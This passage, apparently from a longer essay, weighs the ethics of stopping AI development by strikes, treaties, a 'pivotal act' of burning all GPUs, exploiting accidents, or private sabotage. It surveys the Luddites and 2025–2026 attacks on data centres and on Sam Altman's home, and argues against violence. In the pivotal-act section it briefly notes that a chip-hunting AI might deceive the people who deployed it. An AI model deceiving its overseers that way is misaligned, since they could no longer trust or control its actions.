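If a strike on China carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war as bad as the catastrophe it aimed to prevent, it would do more harm than good in Illustration A, even if it did no other harm. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so a supporter could accept a somewhat higher chance of war. But the risk of the original catastrophe would have to be well above 10%, or the strike far more effective, for attacking a nuclear power to make sense.

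Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, force may be used only after diplomacy has failed, must be aimed narrowly at the dangerous project, and must stop once the threat has gone. They spell out these terms partly to deter cheating and partly to make the power harder to abuse. The limits are sensible, but somebody still has to decide whether a threat exists.

When a danger was serious but not imminent, the UN panel wanted states to take their evidence to the Security Council and, if the Council refused to act, to explore other options before asking again. According to Baxter's summary, the panel did not endorse preventive action by a single state. In *When is it right to fight*, Evans quotes a warning from Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, that states acting without the Council would be a "fundamental challenge" to the principles that had kept the peace since 1945.

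The United States and China could veto any strike on themselves, and no procedure is worth the extinction of humanity. A supporter of force might therefore argue for an exception to the procedure. But states would soon use such an exception for much smaller dangers, because governments that want to attack someone usually believe their own case is exceptional.

### Consent, property and compensation

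Within a country, the authority to remove hardware should come from the legislature. According to the encyclopedia, going to war without the public's authorisation is a wrong in itself, because the government spends the community's resources and exposes it to danger. A president who shut down the AI industry by emergency decree would commit the same kind of wrong.

Congress cannot consent to such a measure on behalf of people in other countries. American law could deprive patients in Nigeria of treatments that American AI might have found, and those patients have no vote in American elections. But AI companies never asked Nigerians whether they accepted a risk of extinction. Neither banning AI nor building it has everyone's consent, and a treaty that many governments have debated and signed is about as close as anyone can get. Some 68,000 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence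 by late 2025, but because they chose to sign, their signatures are little evidence of what the rest of the world wants.

Owners bought their chips legally, so it would be unfair to make them pay for everyone's safety. This is a strong reason to compensate a company whose chips run software for hospitals and banks. It is a weaker reason to compensate a developer that kept building something it believed might kill everyone, and that developer has little reason to complain about losing future profits. Factory workers also deserve help, because they chose neither the risk nor the ban.

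Compensation makes a justified measure fairer, but it cannot justify a bad one. It also does little for people who wanted the technology rather than the money.

### "Burn all GPUs"

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky discusses a way to remove the hardware without any government. He describes a "pivotal act", a single action that the first developer of a powerful AI takes to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI). The developer's AI would do this by making microscopic machines to hunt down the chips.

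Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate burning every GPU. He chose the example as a slight overestimate of how drastic an act would be needed, because anything much weaker would leave some rival free to destroy the world a few months later. But an AI that could find and burn every GPU would itself be extremely dangerous. Its developer would already need to have solved most of the problem of controlling superintelligence, which is a good reason for governments to act before anyone has such an AI.

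The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised plans of this kind in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AI could cause extinction, and that it probably will if the world lets every project continue. But he doesn't think the first successful company should therefore destroy everybody else's hardware. A company with that intention would have to hire people willing to act against the rest of the world, and they would struggle to trust one another. Rivals would hear about the plan from former employees and race harder out of fear. The AI might also be deceiving the people who sent it to attack.

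Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but objects to AI companies doing it. A company could instead show influential outsiders what its AI can do, and they could help bring in regulation. One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, since most organisations weren't worried about AI. That was a fair point in 2022. Legislators have since proposed bans on superintelligence, so outsiders have proved easier to persuade than the commenter expected, though no ban has passed.

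*Pivotal acts means something specific* defends the idea of a decisive act and argues that critics rely on generalities, such as the claim that heroism never makes much difference, and that these would not help if AI were the exception. Critch's objections are more specific, because they concern how the plan would affect the company and its rivals years before anyone carried it out.

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many states and companies could each build part of a network that shuts down rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. Yudkowsky had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening a real solution would be, and thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. Another reader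 asked whether the system would fire on a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia, and worried about false alarms.

Any government that plans to remove hardware should be able to answer these questions. Critch's version still has an advantage, because an institution that thinks the plan has gone wrong can refuse to do its part. The argument about fear applies to states as well as companies, since a country that secretly prepared to destroy everybody else's chips would alarm its rivals. Openly dismantling its own chips would alarm nobody, but it would probably achieve little.

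### Whether accidents could win a ban

A lasting ban needs public support, and a frightening accident might create it. In 2025 the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued that preventing small AI accidents could make human extinction more likely, because the public would stay complacent. They thought it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban on dangerous research.

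Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible for campaigners to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. The strategy might also fail. If an accident killed a few people, companies could call it a fixable glitch, and a near-extinction might come too late. A dangerous AI might also behave well until it was powerful enough to win, so there might be no warning.

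The attack on Hugging Face, which Sanders and Raus used to support opposite policies, fits their point about how people interpret accidents.

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over lost jobs instead. If AI replaced workers quickly, unions around the world might demand a ban, which would also protect humanity from extinction. Slower job losses would weaken the movement, so in the short run the plan might mean speeding up automation and opposing measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income. Some campaigners would push for automation while others organised the workers it hurt.

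They admit this is "ethically dubious" and could backfire. Mass unemployment might bring authoritarians to power, raise tensions between countries, and leave more skilled people willing to commit atrocities. They still think it is better than exploiting accidents, because society normally lets companies replace workers with machines.

That defence is weak. Society allows automation because it makes goods cheaper and benefits almost everyone in the long run. Someone who sped it up to anger workers would be using their suffering as a tool, and Sterri and Skjelbred find much the same fault in the accident plan. The workers would also have to stay unaware that some of their allies had helped put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether campaigners could keep this secret, but a ban won by deceiving its supporters would hardly have their consent.

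A government should not allow an accident in order to make its plan popular. It has even less excuse for this than a campaigner, because protecting its citizens is its job. It should have a plan ready, and it may respond firmly if an accident happens anyway.

### Whether to talk about it

Leahy and Gabe accuse many people in AI safety of privately wanting AI development to stop while publicly supporting milder rules because they fear sounding extreme. They call this lying and say it makes life harder for people who speak openly. One reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Another suspected that many of the accused don't think the risk is that high.

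Both replies are fair, but the public needs to know what the experts believe. A commenter cited Sam Altman, who had once written that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. When senators asked him in 2023 about his worst fear, he spoke of causing "significant harm to the world" and didn't mention extinction. Legislators can't judge whether a drastic measure is proportionate if the people who know most about the danger describe it so vaguely.

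Extreme proposals can also make moderate ones look more reasonable, which campaigners call the radical flank effect. But Bostrom warns that calls for a pause may radicalise some people and unite the industry against any regulation. If nobody heeds them and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to warnings. Critch was particularly worried about people at conferences half-joking that some company should "melt all the chip fabs". They would then insist that they hadn't meant it, but the remark could frighten anyone who didn't realise they were exaggerating.

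Arguments for developing AI faster are just as easy to misuse. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader predicted that people would quote its comparison with surgery to support acceleration and ignore its caveats.

It is much better for a government to decide in advance what evidence would justify removing the hardware, and what compensation the owners would receive, than to improvise after a disaster, when it would be most tempted to use force. Anyone who proposes such a measure should also say who has the authority to carry it out, because otherwise a frightened reader may decide to do it himself.

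## Machine-breaking by private persons, from the Luddites to AI

People use the word "neo-Luddite" both for legislators who want to stop data centre construction and for anarchists who set fire to power cables. Unlike the anarchists, who decide alone what everyone else may keep, the legislators ask the government to act openly, under rules that voters can change and courts can review. The original Luddites were also saboteurs, though they wanted much less than "Luddite" now suggests.

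### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 and signed threatening letters with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where knitters made stockings on frames of a kind their trade had used for two centuries. They objected to employers who cut wages, hired people without apprenticeships or used wide frames to make shoddy stockings. They often broke such an employer's frames and left a neighbour's alone.

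In Yorkshire the dispute was more directly about new technology. Croppers, who finished the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked machines that did the same work with far fewer people. They had asked Parliament to enforce old laws against some of these machines, but it repealed the laws in 1809. In Lancashire, crowds attacked factories that used steam-powered looms.

Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. That April, defenders of a Yorkshire mill fatally wounded two attackers, and a few weeks later Luddites murdered William Horsfall, the owner of another mill. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813 alone.

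Historians disagree about how much the Luddites achieved. Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a way for workers who could not legally form unions to put pressure on employers. It led some Nottinghamshire employers to raise wages for a time. The Yorkshire croppers failed completely. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), cites figures showing that mechanical shears in the county increased from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, when about a third of the croppers had no work.

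Machine-breaking was more effective in 1830, when farm labourers across southern England destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots. Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale. But labour was cheap and the machines saved farmers little money, so many farmers did not much mind losing them, whereas AI companies want their chips much more.

### What neo-Luddites have wanted

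The psychologist Chellis Glendinning revived the Luddite name in 1990 with *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*. She wanted society to dismantle several technologies she thought destructive, including nuclear technology, television and computers. She did not oppose all technology, and her objections to computers were unrelated to superintelligence.

The writer Kirkpatrick Sale smashed a computer on stage in New York in 1995. That year he also bet the magazine editor Kevin Kelly $1,000 that industrial civilisation would collapse by 2020, and he lost. Other neo-Luddites do without the technology they dislike, such as the teenagers who founded the Luddite Club in Brooklyn, who gave up their smartphones.

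Many critics of AI now use the word "Luddite" with pride. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the journalist Brian Merchant describes the Luddites as workers who objected to the way factory owners used machines against them, and sees the same thing happening with AI. These critics mostly worry about wages and working conditions, and some regard talk of human extinction as advertising for AI companies. Others use the word as an insult. In early 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to people who had warned of an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk, who had just helped found OpenAI.

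The word can also suggest terrorism, mainly because of Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician known as the Unabomber. He killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996 (Lubrano 2026, *War Against Technology*). Unlike the Luddites, who earned their living from machines, Kaczynski wanted industrial society to collapse. The people he killed were the owner of a computer shop, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, none of whom had much influence over the course of technology. Computers improved enormously during those years, and nothing suggests that the murders slowed their progress.

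Kaczynski still has admirers among extremists with very different politics. In April 2026 Italian police arrested a man in Rome who ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, and accused him of preparing attacks inspired by Kaczynski.

### Attacks and threats since late 2025

In Europe, anarchists have carried out most of the recent attacks related to AI. They set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre at Meudon, near Paris, in November 2025. In January 2026, an attack on power cables in Berlin cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The groups that claimed responsibility complained about surveillance, weapons and fossil fuels, and Lubrano does not report either group mentioning superintelligence. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September protesters broke into an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres.

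Two attacks in the United States in April targeted people. On 6 April somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note reading "No data centers". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and city officials had approved the rezoning for it five days earlier. The police had not arrested anyone by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

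Four days later, someone firebombed Sam Altman's house. The suspect, a 20-year-old from Texas, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and, according to the federal complaint, told security staff he would burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Investigators found a list of AI executives and investors, and writings in which he predicted that AI would probably wipe out humanity, according to *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. He has pleaded not guilty to federal charges and to state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

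Threats are far more common than attacks. In October CNN reported that police in dozens of American towns had investigated more than 100 incidents related to data centres over the past year. About 70 involved alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks, according to ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. Building sites in several states received more than ten bomb threats. Very few of the threats led to violence, but they took up hundreds of hours of police time and frightened local officials, including the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, who resigned in tears.

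Some of the people threatened had no connection with a data centre. Officials in Tyrone Township, also in Michigan, received messages saying they should be dismembered, although the township had a moratorium on building data centres and none was planned. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* reports that callers in California abused the owner of a construction company whose crew was building houses.

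These attacks are a small part of the opposition to AI. Organisers held 142 protests in 42 states in July alone, according to CBN News' *AI Boom Sparks Growing Backlash Over Data Centers Across America*. McCabe (2026) examined the two April attacks in a CSIS study, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* Exame reports that the study classed both as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no wider campaign. CSIS is mainly worried that part of the movement could come to see violence as legitimate and necessary.

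### How PauseAI and StopAI have responded

After the attack on Altman's house, some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but PauseAI says he had no other involvement. In December 2025 he wrote on the server that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

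PauseAI campaigns through petitions and public education. Its American branch also requires volunteers to sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. The agreement makes clear to members what the group will not accept and gives organisers a reason to remove people early, but it cannot stop a stranger who reads the group's messages.

StopAI is a separate and more confrontational group, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that it also condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. StopAI had faced a harder case in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a man associated with the group. StopAI had expelled him after he renounced nonviolence. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a statement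 that appears to come from StopAI, which says the group had alerted security staff at the leading AI companies. The statement also appealed to the man directly, telling him that he had not yet done anything he could not come back from.

This was a responsible way to handle it. It also shows that when a group believes everyone is about to die, some members may not follow its rule against violence, so the group has to be willing to report them.

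### The argument for sabotage

The best-known modern argument for sabotage is about climate change. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), the Swedish academic Andreas Malm argues that decades of marches and petitions have failed to stop emissions from rising. He thinks campaigners are wrong to credit peaceful protest alone for past victories such as votes for women. He wants part of the climate movement to damage fossil fuel equipment, without hurting anyone, so that investors see it as a bad risk. He still expects governments to do most of the work to end fossil fuel use, and sees sabotage as a way to force them to start.

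Someone who fears AI could argue the same way. If superintelligence will probably kill everyone and governments won't act in time, wrecking some machines seems a minor offence, like breaking a window to rescue a child from a fire. The law sometimes excuses damage done to prevent a greater harm. In 1996 an English jury acquitted four women who had damaged a military jet bound for Indonesia, after they argued that they were trying to prevent its use against civilians in East Timor. They had hurt nobody and had waited for the police to arrest them. But Britain kept delivering the same type of jet to Indonesia.

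Malm's argument is weaker for AI than for the climate. Every tonne of coal that stays in the ground reduces warming slightly, so sabotage could do some good without stopping the whole industry. But the danger from superintelligence depends on whether anyone builds it. Damaging one company's data centre might only let a competitor, possibly a more reckless one, build it first.

### Why most people who fear AI reject sabotage

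Sabotage by individuals would not stop AI development. Destroying a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would remove about 0.02% of the world's stock, and at the current rate of production, manufacturers would replace the chips in about two hours. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres with drones and missiles, and even that is not known to have delayed a leading AI model. An arson attack on the power supply of Tesla's German factory in 2024 cost the company several hundred million euros by its own estimate, but halted production for only several days.

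Sabotage could even make it harder for governments to remove the hardware later. Companies that feared sabotage, like governments that expect air strikes, would have a reason to hide their data centres, and they might move them abroad.

Sabotage also endangers people. Malm's condition that nobody should get hurt is very hard to meet, because data centres have staff at all hours and hospitals may depend on the computers inside. Power cuts are dangerous too, especially in winter, when the Berlin attack took place. A saboteur acting on rumours might attack the wrong building, as the threats in Michigan and California suggest.

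Whether violence discredits a cause is less certain. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that violent protests in the 1960s moved white American voters towards the Republicans, possibly enough to decide the 1968 presidential election, while peaceful protests had the opposite effect. But Brent Simpson and colleagues found a radical flank effect in experiments in 2022, in which a fictional group's radical tactics increased support for a moderate group with the same cause.

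That effect depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. After the attack on Altman's house, Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics in general of inspiring violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The Indian Express' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house* reports that Altman himself suggested "incendiary" language about AI might be making the danger worse, though he also called much of the criticism sincere and valid. PauseAI had to spend time explaining that it had not sent the attacker. Such suspicion harms a movement that needs politicians to vote for its bills.

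The authorities may also respond too broadly. American police and intelligence agencies have begun tracking "anti-tech extremism", according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026). Lubrano and *Beyond Misuse* both warn that treating ordinary critics as a security threat would drive more people towards violence.

Sabotage would be wrong even if it worked better than this, because individuals have no authority to make such a decision for everyone else. A government that wanted to remove AI hardware would have to show that milder measures were inadequate, win a vote and face the courts. A saboteur answers to nobody before acting and may be mistaken. If a thousand people each had a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that an attack was justified, and each acted alone, at least one of them would almost certainly attack. Requiring a collective decision helps protect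 the public from any one person's mistake.

People who say AI will kill everyone may truly believe it even though they are not bombing data centres, contrary to what some sceptics claim. Someone who believes in a danger has no reason to respond in a way that wouldn't reduce it. Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic as anyone, opposes private violence because he thinks only enforceable law, applied everywhere, could stop superintelligence.

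### Civil disobedience

Peaceful civil disobedience avoids most of these objections. The philosopher John Rawls defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change the law or government policy. People who block an office door by sitting in front of it act openly, accept arrest and leave the public to decide whether they are right. They destroy nothing, and the office can reopen once the police remove them.

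American courts seldom accept necessity as a defence for civil disobedience. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court that covers California ruled out the defence for protesters who break one law to object to a different law or policy, partly because they can always petition Congress. People who block an AI company's entrance can therefore expect to be convicted. Accepting the conviction can be part of the protest, since it shows that they are serious without doing much harm to anybody else.

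Organisers of a protest may not be able to control who joins it. A Dutch group opposed to fossil fuels planned a peaceful protest at a Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam. Another group apparently joined in and broke through the fence, and police arrested 150 to 200 people after the site was damaged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. Organisers can reduce this risk by training participants and calling off an action when strangers arrive with tools, but cannot eliminate it.

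PauseAI's American branch avoids the problem by forbidding its volunteers to break the law. This is sensible for a group that also lobbies legislators, and the past year's bills and local moratoria show that lawful campaigning can get results. StopAI's blockades attract attention that petitions do not, and they are defensible as long as they stay peaceful and don't trap anyone inside.

Governments can help reduce the violence by giving people a fair hearing. PauseAI warns that frightened people are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful outlets, and Abrams (2026) likewise proposes a democratic remedy in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*. In Tyrone Township, officials refused at a public meeting to say whether they had signed secrecy agreements with a data centre developer, and a video of the refusal set off the threats. They had signed none, and the township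 supervisor later said they could simply have answered the question.
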